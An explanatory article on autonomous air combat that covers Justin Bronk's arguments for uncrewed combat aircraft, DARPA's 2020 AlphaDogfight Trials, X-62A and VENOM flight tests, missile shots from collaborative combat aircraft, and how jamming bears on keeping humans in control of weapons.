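# Justin Bronk on AI Pilots and Autonomous Air Combat

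## Justin Bronk and the 2020 simulated dogfights

Justin Bronk is the Senior Research Fellow for Airpower and Technology at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. He writes on fighter aircraft, Russian and Chinese air defences, the air war over Ukraine and uncrewed combat aircraft. He wrote his doctoral thesis at King's College London on how Britain has developed its combat aircraft. He is a private pilot, not a military one. According to his RUSI profile, he has more than 300 hours in light aircraft and gliders, and over 30 hours with ten air forces in the back seat of fast jets, including the Typhoon, the F-16 and the MiG-29.

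Bronk has worked for years on how much of a combat pilot's job an uncrewed aircraft can do. In July 2020 he published a paper urging Britain to consider an uncrewed design in place of its planned new fighter, Tempest, though he expected pilots to keep flying some missions. In The Telegraph's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, he said the closest thing to a fully autonomous weapon in the Ukraine war was the Brimstone missile, which can search an area its operators have assigned and attack the vehicles it finds there.

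A month after the Tempest paper, software beat an American fighter pilot in all five rounds of a simulated dogfight. Bronk's published work addresses autonomous air combat in general rather than this contest, so the arguments here about what the result meant come from the engineers who built the software, the officials who paid for it, and several military pilots who thought the fight was unfair.

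### Dogfights, missiles and software that learns

A dogfight, or within-visual-range combat, is a fight in which each aircraft manoeuvres to aim its weapons at an opponent close enough to see. In beyond-visual-range combat, pilots use sensors and missiles against aircraft too far away to see. Missiles have made gun duels very rare. According to The Economist's *Fighter aircraft will soon get AI pilots* (2020), the last recorded one took place 32 years earlier, near the end of the Iran–Iraq war, when an Iranian F-4 shot down an Iraqi Su-22 with its cannon.

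Air forces still teach dogfighting, partly because it makes handling the aircraft instinctive and frees the pilot to think about harder problems. The American military had a similar reason for starting its software with dogfights. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the work, accepted that dogfights were becoming less likely. Trevithick (2020), in *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight*, quotes him calling them "a gateway into these more demanding scenarios", including suppressing enemy air defences by jamming or destroying the radars and missiles that defend an area.

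The software was an AI agent, a program that chooses an aircraft's manoeuvres by itself and is usually trained by machine learning. Most of the best agents in 2020 were trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each moment the agent receives a description of the situation (the state), picks an action, and gets a number (the reward). Over many repetitions it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to maximise the total reward. It does not need to be shown good manoeuvres, but its designers have to decide what earns a reward, and the policy can collect rewards in ways they did not foresee.

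One of the competing teams, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, published its method in full. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, trained their agent to find the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)) \,\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$, $\mathcal{H}$ measures how varied the policy's choices are in state $s_t$, and $\alpha$ sets how much that variety counts. When $\alpha$ is zero, this is ordinary reinforcement learning. The extra term rewards the agent for varying its choices, so it keeps trying new moves instead of settling on the first one that works.

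### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the AlphaDogfight Trials between September 2019 and August 2020 as a preliminary to Air Combat Evolution, a larger programme intended to put AI agents into real aircraft. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulation and organised the events. *AlphaDogfight Trials*, a 2022 paper by DeMay, White and colleagues at the laboratory, describes a field of eight teams that included a university research institute, several small companies and Lockheed Martin. The winner, Heron Systems of Maryland, had about 30 employees.

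All the agents flew the same simulated F-16 in JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft responds to its controls. They had to work the stick, rudder and throttle, which was harder than the task in much of the earlier research, where an agent might just choose "climb" or "turn left" from a menu. The simulator accepted new inputs 50 times per simulated second.

Each fight set one aircraft against one other, with guns only. The guns fired no simulated bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent lay between 500 and 3,000 feet ahead, inside a cone two degrees wide projecting from the nose. Damage per second depended on the distance $d$ in feet:

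$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

The rate was therefore 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet, and zero at 3,000 feet. The cone was about 17 feet across at 500 feet and about 105 feet across at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or it dropped below 1,000 feet. If neither aircraft had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

In November 2019 and January 2020, the teams flew against agents written by the laboratory. The simplest, nicknamed "Zombie", flew straight and level like a cruise missile. The best had trained by playing against older copies of itself. The teams' agents fought one another in May 2020, and the final event took place over three days in August, online because of the pandemic. Heron beat Aurora Flight Sciences by 17 kills to 2 in the semi-final and Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4 in the final.

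Heron's agent, Falco, then fought a pilot known publicly by his call sign, Banger. He flew F-16s for the District of Columbia Air National Guard and had graduated from the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, which trains expert instructors. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset for the five fights, which began from neutral positions at different altitudes. Falco won all five.

Five fights against one pilot is a small sample, but Lockheed Martin's agent, which used a different learning algorithm, also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0 during the final event. The second result makes it hard to attribute Heron's win to luck or to a peculiarity of its program.

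### How Falco trained, and how it won

Brett Darcey, then Heron's vice president, described the training in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020). Heron began with the same family of algorithms as Lockheed Martin, but its results stopped improving, and it switched to proximal policy optimisation around February or March 2020. The reward was simple, based mainly on the angle between Falco's nose and the target and on the distance to the target. Many versions of the agent then competed in a league, and Heron kept the winners.

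Darcey put Falco's experience at 31 years of flight time. The interviewer cited four billion training steps over five weeks, and Darcey thought each step represented about a tenth of a second, which would total a little under 13 years, not 31. Even the lower figure is more than 100,000 flight hours. Rafael Ichaso, a Spanish fighter pilot and instructor who discussed the trials in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published by JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, had logged a little over 2,700.

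All this practice produced a tactic that pilots avoid. Two fighters that start a dogfight on equal terms usually fly towards each other and pass close by, a moment called the merge. A pilot trained in the standard manoeuvres then tries to get behind the other aircraft and stay there. Falco opened fire before the merge, while the aircraft were still approaching each other. They close so fast at that point that the target crosses the cone for only an instant. A human pilot would rarely line up that shot, but Falco did so repeatedly.

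Heron had not programmed its agent to attack head-on. According to Darcey, as the agents in the league became good at conventional manoeuvring, more of their fights ended in draws because neither could hold its nose on the other for long. Agents that shot head-on broke the deadlock and rose through the league. Lockheed Martin's agent developed similar behaviour through a more deliberate design. It switched among three separately trained policies, one for getting behind an opponent and two for shooting. The reward for the shooting policies ignored which way the opponent was facing, so they learned to attack from every side, including from straight ahead.

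After four losses, Banger said that "the kind of standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working", Verdict reported. In the fifth fight he changed tactics and turned hard out of the plane in which the two aircraft were circling. This denied Falco the early shots, and Banger lasted longer but still lost. Darcey said that when opponents avoided the head-on pass, Falco could fly conventional manoeuvres well enough to get behind them. The trick shot therefore explains how quickly Banger lost the earlier fights, but probably not the entire 5–0 result.

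### What the simulation left out

The simulator gave Falco, like every other agent, its opponent's position, velocity, attitude and remaining health, with no sensor error. Banger had to turn his head to keep his opponent in sight. To narrow this gap, the laboratory worked with pilots to design a display that showed him range, closing speed and relative altitude, and marked the enemy aircraft with a circle and an enlarged outline. He still had to find and read this information while flying. The error-free data probably helped Falco more than any of the simulation's other simplifications, because a shot through a two-degree cone depends on knowing exactly where the target will be.

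In the Heritage Foundation's *Are The Days Of Manned Fighters REALLY Numbered?*, a former fighter pilot showed how much such information helps by describing a training sortie over Korea in which he could hear his two opponents telling each other what they were about to do. He "killed" both in all five engagements, and he considered those cues minor compared with what the simulation gave Falco.

It is harder to tell which side the absence of missiles favoured. In *Welcome to the future of air combat*, an analysis for the Royal Aeronautical Society, Hunt argued that a guns-only fight kept Banger from using the wider range of weapons and tricks that an experienced pilot knows, which would mean the rule favoured the agent. Ichaso suspected that a beyond-visual-range contest might have gone even worse for the human, because fighting at long range means computing distances, heights, speeds and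 missile performance very fast. Neither man had a test to support his view, but guns-only rules did reward precise aim, which was Falco's best skill.

The trials also had no jamming or deception, which favoured the agent because its whole performance depended on correct data. A pilot who can see his opponent through the canopy can still do so when his radar fails. Ichaso's guess about long-range combat also covered electronic warfare, and he expected the complexity to put the human at a disadvantage. But an agent would first have to work out where its enemy was from incomplete and sometimes false readings, and no agent in the trials did that.

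The one-against-one format favoured Falco. Neither side had a wingman or a second enemy, and neither had to manage fuel or follow rules on when it could shoot. Hunt complained that Falco only had to plan for the next five to ten seconds, and he thought an aircraft flown that way would be shot down in a battle with many participants. Darcey partly agreed, conceding that Falco could not take instructions and that in a two-against-two fight it would have acted as if its partner would make the same head-on passes. A human partner would not, and Falco would then "have a problem".

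Banger could not be killed in the simulator and had no need to fear a collision, so in principle he was as free to take risks as the AI, but only the AI used that freedom. Pope and colleagues list two ways for an aircraft to lose health, gunfire and flying too low, and ramming the opponent is not among them. They also did not penalize their own agent's shooting policies for coming too close. Banger kept the habits of a pilot who flies real aircraft, and he passed up low-probability shots that would have lost him speed and position. An agent penalized for collisions in training might have learned a more cautious merge, but none of the published results tests this.

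*An Australian Perspective on Alpha Dogfight* (Jovanovich, 2020) lists two conditions that worked against the agent. The organisers did not let agents keep learning during the contest, whereas Banger could study each defeat and adapt, as he did before the fifth fight. Falco was also flying a model of an F-16, an aircraft designed around the limits of the human body, and an airframe built without those limits could turn harder. Beyond these two conditions, Banger had the advantage of sitting in a chair on the ground, whereas a real pilot in a hard turn strains against several times his own weight and may lose consciousness.

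The last simplification was computing power. The agents ran on a rack of computers, which Ichaso wrote in 2022 could not then fit in a fighter. Pope and colleagues also found that when they moved their agent to a different model of graphics processor, identical inputs gave outputs that differed by around a millionth. Repeated 50 times a second, these differences sent the simulated aircraft off course, sometimes far enough to turn a win into a loss, even though everything else in the simulator stayed the same from one run to the next. The team fixed the problem by cutting off the later decimal places.

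### What DARPA wanted, and what its critics answered

In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Javorsek said the aim was "to earn the respect of a fighter pilot", and eventually of fighter pilots generally, by showing that an agent could quickly learn and use the basic manoeuvres. DARPA did not intend the trials to be a fair fight, and Javorsek spoke of the agent beating a human "in this limited environment". Under the plan behind the trials, software would handle tactical tasks such as dogfighting while a pilot in the cockpit supervised several aircraft as a battle manager. This depended on pilots trusting the software enough to hand over the controls in a fight.

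When asked about critics who said the agent had a great advantage, Darcey replied that it "absolutely" had. He said Heron knew the agent would receive perfect information, and that the point was to show the technology deserved to be taken seriously. He also denied that Heron was trying to replace crewed fighters.

Jovanovich, an Australian wing commander and test pilot, thought the fight had been unfair to both sides in different ways and that arguing over the balance was unproductive. She doubted that the unfairness alone explained the score, because a dogfight after the merge is "largely a physics problem". Both sides are fully committed, so there is little risk to weigh, and there is no one to coordinate with. A human solves the equations by trained intuition, with some error, while a good enough machine can calculate the answer and, other things being equal, should win every time. The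 result is therefore limited evidence about the rest of a fighter pilot's job, since identifying targets, judging risks and working with other people do not reduce to mechanics.

This seems the best reading of the trials, but the calculation depends on accurate measurements, and nobody at AlphaDogfight tested the same agent against the same pilot with blurred or missing data. Without that test, it is unclear how much of Falco's performance came from its skill at flying and how much from the information it received. Lockheed Martin's engineers listed imperfect information as future work.

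Hunt wrote that commentators had confused "test" with "prove", and that the organisers had sensibly kept the variables to a minimum to see what an agent could do at that stage. DARPA's own manager did not always keep to this distinction. In *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, a set of conference slides, Javorsek (2021) stated that the competition "proves AI outperforms human in aspects of air combat". That is fair for aiming and close manoeuvring with perfect data. On the same slide, he described it as "not debatable" that pilots without AI assistance will lose to an adversary who has it. That may well turn out to be true, but the trials did not test it, because no human in them fought with an AI assistant.

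The simulated dogfights did not measure trust either. DARPA left that to the next stage, which would test the algorithms, and pilots' confidence in them, on actual aircraft. Javorsek's slides showed a progression from simulation to small commercial drones, then an L-39 jet trainer, and finally the F-16. Heron planned to start with cheap drones two or three feet across "because we are going to crash them", Darcey said. At first it would continue to supply the opponent's position artificially, then withdraw that help as the agent proved itself. Shield AI bought Heron in 2021. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that a direct descendant of Falco later flew a modified F-16 against a crewed one.

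## What flight tests have shown since 2022

Heron's simulated wins did not show whether an agent trained on a computer could fly a real fighter. DARPA and the US Air Force tested this on the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 based at Edwards Air Force Base in California. It had been a research jet for decades, and engineers can alter how it handles. The 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 led to the first dogfights between a jet flown by an AI agent and one flown by a person.

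### The X-62A experiment

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) is the Air Force's own account of the X-62A tests. Machine learning had long been barred from flight-control software because of the risk and because there was no independent way to overrule it. The X-62A therefore carried safety pilots who could disconnect the agent at any time. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes between the two jets. According to Kohler, the safety pilots never had to disconnect the agent during the dogfights.

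Across the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. Kohler does not break the figure down, so it is unclear how many changes corrected faults and how many added new abilities. The total still suggests that moving an agent into an aircraft took substantial further software work.

Engineers call the underlying difficulty the sim-to-real gap. Reinforcement learning fits a policy to the simulator it trains in. If the real aircraft rolls slightly more slowly than the simulated one, the same stick movement leaves it pointing in a different direction, and the agent must make its next decision from a different situation. Tiny rounding differences had already kept Lockheed Martin's agent from winning some simulated fights, and the differences between a real F-16 and its computer model are far larger. TWZ's *Next Big Challenge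 For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies* reported that Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, said the team had found "many deviations" from the simulations.

The remedy was to alternate between simulation and flight. *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) describes agents that learned in a simulator, flew on the X-62A, and then trained again in a simulator using data from those flights. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told Copp that until an agent actually flies, "it's all guesswork".

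Nobody announced who won the 2023 dogfights, and Valpiani said he could not discuss the result for "national security reasons", according to TWZ. The best public evidence on how the agents compared with a human pilot comes from a flight on 2 May 2024, when Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, sat in the front seat of the X-62A while agents flew it against a crewed F-16. A pilot was also aboard to take over if necessary, and neither side fired live rounds.

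DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* (2024) quotes Kendall's description of the flight. He pressed a button on his stick to start the automation in "about 10 or a dozen" situations, and he saw three versions of the agent. The opposing pilot had two or three thousand hours of experience. Kendall called it "roughly an even fight" and said the automation would have done better against a less experienced pilot. He also said the technology was "not quite ready yet".

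This is one official's impression of one flight, and he was a strong supporter of the programme. He gave no scores, and his remark about less experienced pilots was a prediction, since he saw only one opponent. Copp, reporting on the same visit, was more favourable to the software and wrote that some versions were already beating human pilots. Both accounts can be true if some agents were better than others.

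An even fight is a much weaker result than Falco's 5–0. The agents may have lost much of their advantage when they left the simulator, but the pilot, the agents and the rules were all different, so the two results don't establish that.

### What can happen in 1.1 seconds

Kohler wrote that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other "at 1,200 miles per hour" in the nose-to-nose passes. Valpiani used the same speed for "closure", the rate at which the gap between two aircraft shrinks. That reading is plausible, since it requires each jet to fly at about 600 mph, and Copp put the speed on Kendall's flight at more than 550 mph. A closing speed of 1,200 mph is 1,760 feet per second, so two jets flying straight at each other from 2,000 feet apart would meet in

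$$t = \frac{2000\ \text{ft}}{1760\ \text{ft/s}} \approx 1.1\ \text{s}$$

A simulator can pause while the agent calculates. In flight, the opponent keeps moving while instruments measure its position, a computer chooses a manoeuvre, the control surfaces move and the aircraft responds. If the information reaching the agent is a tenth of a second old, the opponent is 176 feet closer than the data indicate.

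An agent can correct for much of this by assuming that the opponent has kept its last known speed and direction, but the correction fails when the opponent turns. An aircraft turning at five times the force of gravity, the load Kendall experienced, departs from a straight path by less than a foot in a tenth of a second, about 20 feet in half a second, and about 100 feet in 1.1 seconds. A short, steady delay is therefore manageable, but losing the data for even a second can ruin an attack.

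Position errors also matter more at shorter range. If the agent places its opponent 30 feet to one side of its true position, its aim is off by about 0.6 degrees at 3,000 feet and 3.4 degrees at 500 feet. In the AlphaDogfight simulation, a target took damage only within one degree of the attacker's nose, so this error would spoil a shot at 500 feet but not one at 3,000. At this closing speed, the opponent would be in the firing zone, from 3,000 feet down to 500, for 1.4 seconds.

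A real aircraft can also collide with its opponent. Valpiani spoke of trusting these aircraft "within 500 feet" of each other, a distance they would cover in less than 0.3 seconds at this speed. A person takes about that long to react. A safety pilot who waited until the aircraft were that close would probably be too late, so the agent itself has to keep a safe distance.

### How the agent knew where its opponent was

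The X-62A located the other F-16 using data sent by that aircraft, rather than its own sensors. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed Air Combat Evolution for DARPA, said the team had fitted pods to both aircraft and connected them by a data link. The crewed F-16 transmitted its own state to the X-62A, which an enemy would not do, and the X-62A passed the information to the agent.

Hefron denied that this gave the agent perfect information. He told reporters that there was "still noise in that data" and that it was not as clean as in a simulation. At the same briefing, Valpiani called it "perfect state data". Neither gave figures for the error or delay, so the flights show that an agent could tolerate some imperfection, but not how much.

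The data link was a sensible choice for a first experiment, because it let the team study the flying separately from the sensing. The flights removed several of AlphaDogfight's simplifications. The aircraft were subject to real aerodynamics, the agent ran on equipment that fitted inside a fighter, and the human opponent had to endure real g-forces and avoid a real collision. But each fight still involved only two aircraft, nobody fired a weapon, and the agent received its opponent's position over the data link.

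Replacing the data link is difficult because fighter sensors work best at a distance. A radar in the nose covers only a cone in front of the aircraft, and in a turning fight the opponent spends much of its time above, beside or behind it. A close opponent also moves across the sensor's view much faster. An aircraft crossing at 600 mph moves about one degree per second at ten miles, and 25 degrees per second at 2,000 feet. A sensor that loses the opponent has to search a large part of the sky to find it again.

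Cameras can cover every direction, but a single image gives a target's direction without its distance or closing speed, and cloud or glare can spoil it. Radars on other aircraft or on the ground could send tracks, but TWZ notes that these may merge when friend and enemy are very close together, just when the agent most needs to tell them apart. The article suggests that a future aircraft could combine small radars and infrared cameras around its body, or share sensor data with other drones.

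In April 2026, the Test Pilot School took a first step towards having the agent find other aircraft with onboard sensors, in a programme called HAVE HEAT. The X-62A carried a Legion Pod, a Lockheed Martin sensor that detects aircraft by their heat, and the agent used its live data to steer towards another aircraft. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, called this an autonomous intercept "in real time". Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, reported 27 intercepts over eight flights, all against a T-38 jet trainer. Lockheed Martin said earlier tests had relied more on simulated target information.

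HAVE HEAT is the clearest advance on the 2023 flights because the agent no longer needed data from a cooperating target. It is harder to judge how demanding the task was, since Ryan and Kohler did not say how many attempts failed or whether the T-38 tried to escape. Intercepting an aircraft that flies steadily ahead is much easier than dogfighting, because the target can stay in the sensor's view throughout. Neither writer mentioned weapons or named the X-62A's crew on these flights, though the school's practice has been to carry safety pilots.

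Heat sensors still have trouble measuring distance. *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Legion IRST Networking with Pod-to-Pod Data Link* (D'Urso, 2026) describes a partial solution that the company demonstrated in September 2026. Two F-16s shared data from their Legion Pods and could calculate the range to several aircraft almost at once. Each pod supplies a direction, and the target lies where the two lines cross. This would help a pair of fighters at long range more than a single aircraft in a tight turn. The Air Force also plans to fit the X-62A with a radar.

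### From one test aircraft to a fleet, and to longer range

The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, which limits how much flying the agents can do. The Air Force therefore began converting six ordinary F-16s in a project called VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Operations Model). In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying the first of them from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the modifications had started two years earlier.

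A pilot stays in the cockpit of a VENOM aircraft, monitors the agent, and can flip a switch to change between human and AI control. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general and a DARPA programme manager, said engineers had automated the flight controls and sensors "without changing the jet's core software". DARPA's announcement doesn't mention weapons, a real or simulated opponent, or any measure of how well the agent flew. The test mainly showed that the conversion works on a standard fighter, so an air force could test agents on several aircraft together.

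DARPA wants to use the VENOM aircraft in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which moves the research from dogfights to combat beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side. Mock dogfights flown by AI had become routine by September 2026, and long-range combat was the next step, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.

At longer range, a delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters, because two jets 40 miles apart and closing at 1,200 mph need two minutes to meet. But the agent has to build its picture of the enemy from incomplete sensor data, and it may take minutes to learn whether a decision to shoot or turn away was right. That wait makes training harder, because the eventual reward gives little indication of which earlier action earned it. Valpiani said AI had "tremendous potential" to help people manage this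 kind of fight, but that "many hard questions remain" about how it would perform and whether anyone could trust it in a real war.

In November 2026 Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported that AI agents developed by Saab, the Swedish maker of the Gripen fighter, had controlled a Gripen E in beyond-visual-range combat scenarios after millions of simulated flight hours. Saab used an operational fighter instead of a research aircraft because the Gripen E's design lets engineers add new software easily. The company wants its agents either to assist a pilot in the cockpit or to fly an uncrewed aircraft alongside a crewed one.

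The Gripen E has one seat, so a pilot was presumably aboard. Halldale did not report who supervised the agent, whether the opponent was a real or simulated aircraft, whether the scenarios included weapons, or who would have authorised their use. It reported that real flight had "validated" the agents' ability in long-range combat, but gave no result, no details of the opponent and no comparison with human pilots. The trials as reported therefore establish only that Saab's agents can control the aircraft in such scenarios.

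### Missiles from aircraft with no one aboard

The flights described so far all used aircraft built for a pilot. In a separate programme, the US Air Force is buying collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), uncrewed jets designed to work with crewed fighters. In June 2026 it ordered two designs, Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A, into production, and by the end of November both had fired a missile.

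The YFQ-44A went first, in a test the Air Force announced in July. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, it fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a "digital target" over the Mojave Desert. Before that, engineers flew the jet with inert missiles to check its handling, then tested in simulation whether it carried out an operator's commands correctly.

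In *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, Trevithick (2026) quotes Anduril's Mark Shushnar describing the sequence of the test. The aircraft took off, its software received a track showing where the target was supposed to be, an operator ordered the attack, and the aircraft fired. The software therefore did not have to find an enemy or manoeuvre against one that was fighting back.

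Reports conflict on whether the missile was inert. An Air Force spokesperson said it was (Air Force Times, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, 2026), but D'Urso noticed a yellow band on it in the photographs and took this as the marking of an explosive warhead (*YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*, 2026). The difference hardly affects what the test showed, because there was no physical target. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, said the missile "was tracking the target" but declined to give further details (Breaking Defense, *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone*, 2026). He probably meant that it steered towards a position supplied electronically, since its radar had nothing to detect.

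The Air Force grounded the YFQ-42A for a month in the spring after one crashed in the California desert, Breaking Defense reported. In November it fired an AIM-120 over the China Lake range (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*), again at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, considered the weapons bay the important part. A missile carried inside the aircraft does not add to its radar signature, whereas the YFQ-44A has to carry its missiles under the wings.

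Other countries had already fired missiles at physical targets. According to Trevithick, a Turkish Kizilelma drone launched two missiles in December 2025, one of them at a target drone. Later that month, an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat hit a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120. These tests exercised the weapons more fully than the American shots because a target drone gives a missile something to find and follow, but neither pitted an AI agent against an experienced pilot.

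US Air Force policy allows only a human operator to decide to release a weapon from a CCA. General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said the July test showed that the aircraft could "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are consistent if a person chooses the target and orders the attack while software handles the steps that follow. On that reading, the YFQ-44A had less freedom to choose its target than the Brimstone missile Bronk described in Ukraine.

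The operator can also be in another aircraft. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, October 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot gave "high-level directives" from the cockpit to an uncrewed FQ-44, the production version of Anduril's jet. This is close to the battle-manager role DARPA had planned for pilots in 2020, but it works only if the pilot's orders reach the uncrewed aircraft.

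## Jamming, target identification and the demands of a whole mission

Before an AI agent starts a dogfight, people have already found the other aircraft, identified it as an enemy and judged that an attack is allowed. Bronk's case for uncrewed combat aerial vehicles (UCAVs) depends on software doing much of that work too. His case requires mission autonomy, the ability to complete a whole combat mission, including the use of weapons, without a person directing the aircraft in flight.

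Bronk mainly has in mind the suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD). In RUSI's *The Global Combat Air Programme is Writing Cheques that Defence Can’t Cash* (2023), he proposed a small British fleet of stealthy UCAVs for SEAD and reconnaissance over defended territory. He considered ground-based air defence the most threatening part of Russia's conventional forces and thought NATO was badly short of the means to deal with it.

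### One SEAD sortie

In August 2005, two of Boeing's experimental X-45A UCAVs flew a simulated SEAD mission from Edwards Air Force Base. According to Boeing (2005), the aircraft's software worked out a route through a 30-by-60-mile practice area, and a pilot on the ground approved it. The targets were radars and missile launchers that planners had identified beforehand. When a new simulated threat appeared during the flight, the aircraft evaded it, and their software compared position, weapons and fuel to decide which should attack. The pilot authorised the attack, and the chosen aircraft simulated dropping its weapons. The pair then destroyed a second simulated target and flew home.

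A real sortie would be harder at almost every step. A missile crew can move its launcher after a satellite has photographed it, switch off its radar or leave an inflatable decoy behind. The UCAV must not hit friendly aircraft or mistake them for enemies, even though some may be keeping radio silence. Rules of engagement, the orders governing what a force may attack and when, might forbid a strike on a launcher parked beside a hospital. The UCAV also has to decide when to abort because it is short of fuel, damaged or unable to identify its target with enough confidence. If it aborts too readily, the missile battery can still shoot at the crewed aircraft following behind.

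Falco, the agent that won the 2020 trials, faced none of this. Its designers could also score every fight within minutes, which made trial-and-error training possible. Building a simulator to train an agent when to hold fire is much harder, because the designers have to guess how a real enemy will try to fool the agent.

### Why Bronk thinks the aircraft must be able to act alone

Bronk's 2023 argument runs as follows:

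1. Russian electronic warfare can detect the control link of a remotely piloted aircraft and block or override it, however stealthy the airframe.
2. UCAVs have to work in places where Russia does this.
3. They must therefore be able to carry out their main tasks, including lethal ones, without real-time human control.

He added that commanders need not use the aircraft this way in situations short of war.

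Stealth shaping reduces an aircraft's radar echo but doesn't hide its radio transmissions, so detection is a real danger. Overriding the link is much harder than detecting it, because the enemy has to send commands that the aircraft accepts as genuine, which encryption is designed to prevent. Bronk gave no example of Russia taking over a military aircraft in this way, but blocking the link is enough for his argument.

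Blocking is mostly a matter of distance. Radio power in open air falls with the square of the distance travelled. If a controller and a jammer transmit at equal power through similar antennas, the ratio of jamming to command signal at the aircraft is

$$\frac{J}{S} = \left(\frac{d_c}{d_j}\right)^2$$

where $d_c$ is the distance to the controller and $d_j$ the distance to the jammer. With the controller 200 km away and the jammer 20 km away, the jamming is 100 times stronger than the command. A SEAD aircraft flies towards the enemy, so its position gets worse as it nears the target.

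In *Mass Precision Strike*, a RUSI paper on drones for land forces, Bronk and Watling (2024) describe the same problem for drones that fly deep into enemy territory. They add that jamming overwhelms the receiver, so a drone can often still send data when it can no longer receive its operator's commands. An operator might therefore see live pictures of a missile launcher but be unable to order the drone to attack it.

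### Ways to keep a person in contact

Engineers can counter jamming with a directional link, which accepts commands only from the controller's direction and so shuts out most jammers elsewhere. If the aircraft's antenna is 1,000 times more sensitive in that direction than in the jammer's, the command in the example above becomes ten times stronger than the jamming. This suits SEAD missions, where the controller is usually behind the aircraft and the jammers are mostly ahead. Radios can also hop rapidly between frequencies, although Bronk and Watling warn that specialist jammers can follow the hopping pattern. Their evidence includes the inspection of a captured Russian system, the Shipovnik-Aero.

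They consider satellite links robust too, because it is hard to line a jammer up with the antenna. The delay makes these links unsuitable for steering an aircraft continuously, but they can still be used to update its orders. That suits a UCAV, which can fly itself and needs a person only for the occasional decision. Their paper excludes UCAVs, but the stabilised antenna, which is too big for small drones, should be less of a problem on a large jet.

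So Bronk's later work gives some reason to doubt that Russia could always cut off a UCAV's communications. But the aircraft could still be detected when it transmits. A person needs to see what it sees before approving an unexpected target, and sending pictures takes longer than reporting a position.

Another option is to put the controller in a crewed fighter nearby. Asia Times reported a US plan to fit 143 F-22s with tablets and supporting hardware, at about $86,000 each, so their pilots could direct uncrewed aircraft over the F-22's secure data link. If the uncrewed aircraft were 10 km from the controller and 20 km from the jammer, the command signal would be four times stronger than the jamming, even with simple antennas. But a fighter that stays within 10 km of a UCAV attacking a missile battery will probably come within range of the battery itself. This arrangement makes more sense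 for air-to-air combat than for SEAD, where the main reason to send an uncrewed aircraft is to keep crews away from the missiles.

The most cautious choice is to program the UCAV to return home whenever it loses contact. A person then controls every attack, but the enemy can defeat the mission with a jammer alone. The return flight may also be hard, because an enemy jamming the control link may well be jamming satellite navigation too. The aircraft can estimate its position from its own movements, but the error grows with time. It can also match camera images to a stored map, but this fails over snow or featureless ground.

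A UCAV that loses contact could finish attacks that a person had already approved, instead of returning home or choosing its own targets. Cruise missiles already do this against fixed targets. Russia's Lancet-3M attack drone does something similar at short range, where it can home in on an object its operator has designated even if jamming then cuts the link. This option weakens the inference from Bronk's premises to his conclusion, because an aircraft can complete a lethal task without real-time control and still attack only what a person selected before it lost contact.

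It does not cover a launcher that moved an hour ago or one that nobody knew about. Those are the targets that make SEAD dangerous, and Bronk's argument holds up well for them. An air force that wants UCAVs to hunt mobile launchers under heavy jamming must either let software choose some targets or accept that many sorties will fail. The number of failures depends on how often Russia could break a good military link, and there is little public evidence on this. Bronk and Watling report that only about one in five of Ukraine's small first-person-view attack drones reaches a target, partly because of jamming, but those drones carry cheap radios, so the figure is a poor guide to how a UCAV would perform.

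### What the X-45, X-47B and GJ-11 did

To show that his proposal was feasible, Bronk wrote that the United States had tested UCAVs with a high degree of autonomy, "including target acquisition and weapons employment", as early as 2005 with the X-45 and later with the X-47B and others. He added that China already had the GJ-11 UCAV in service.

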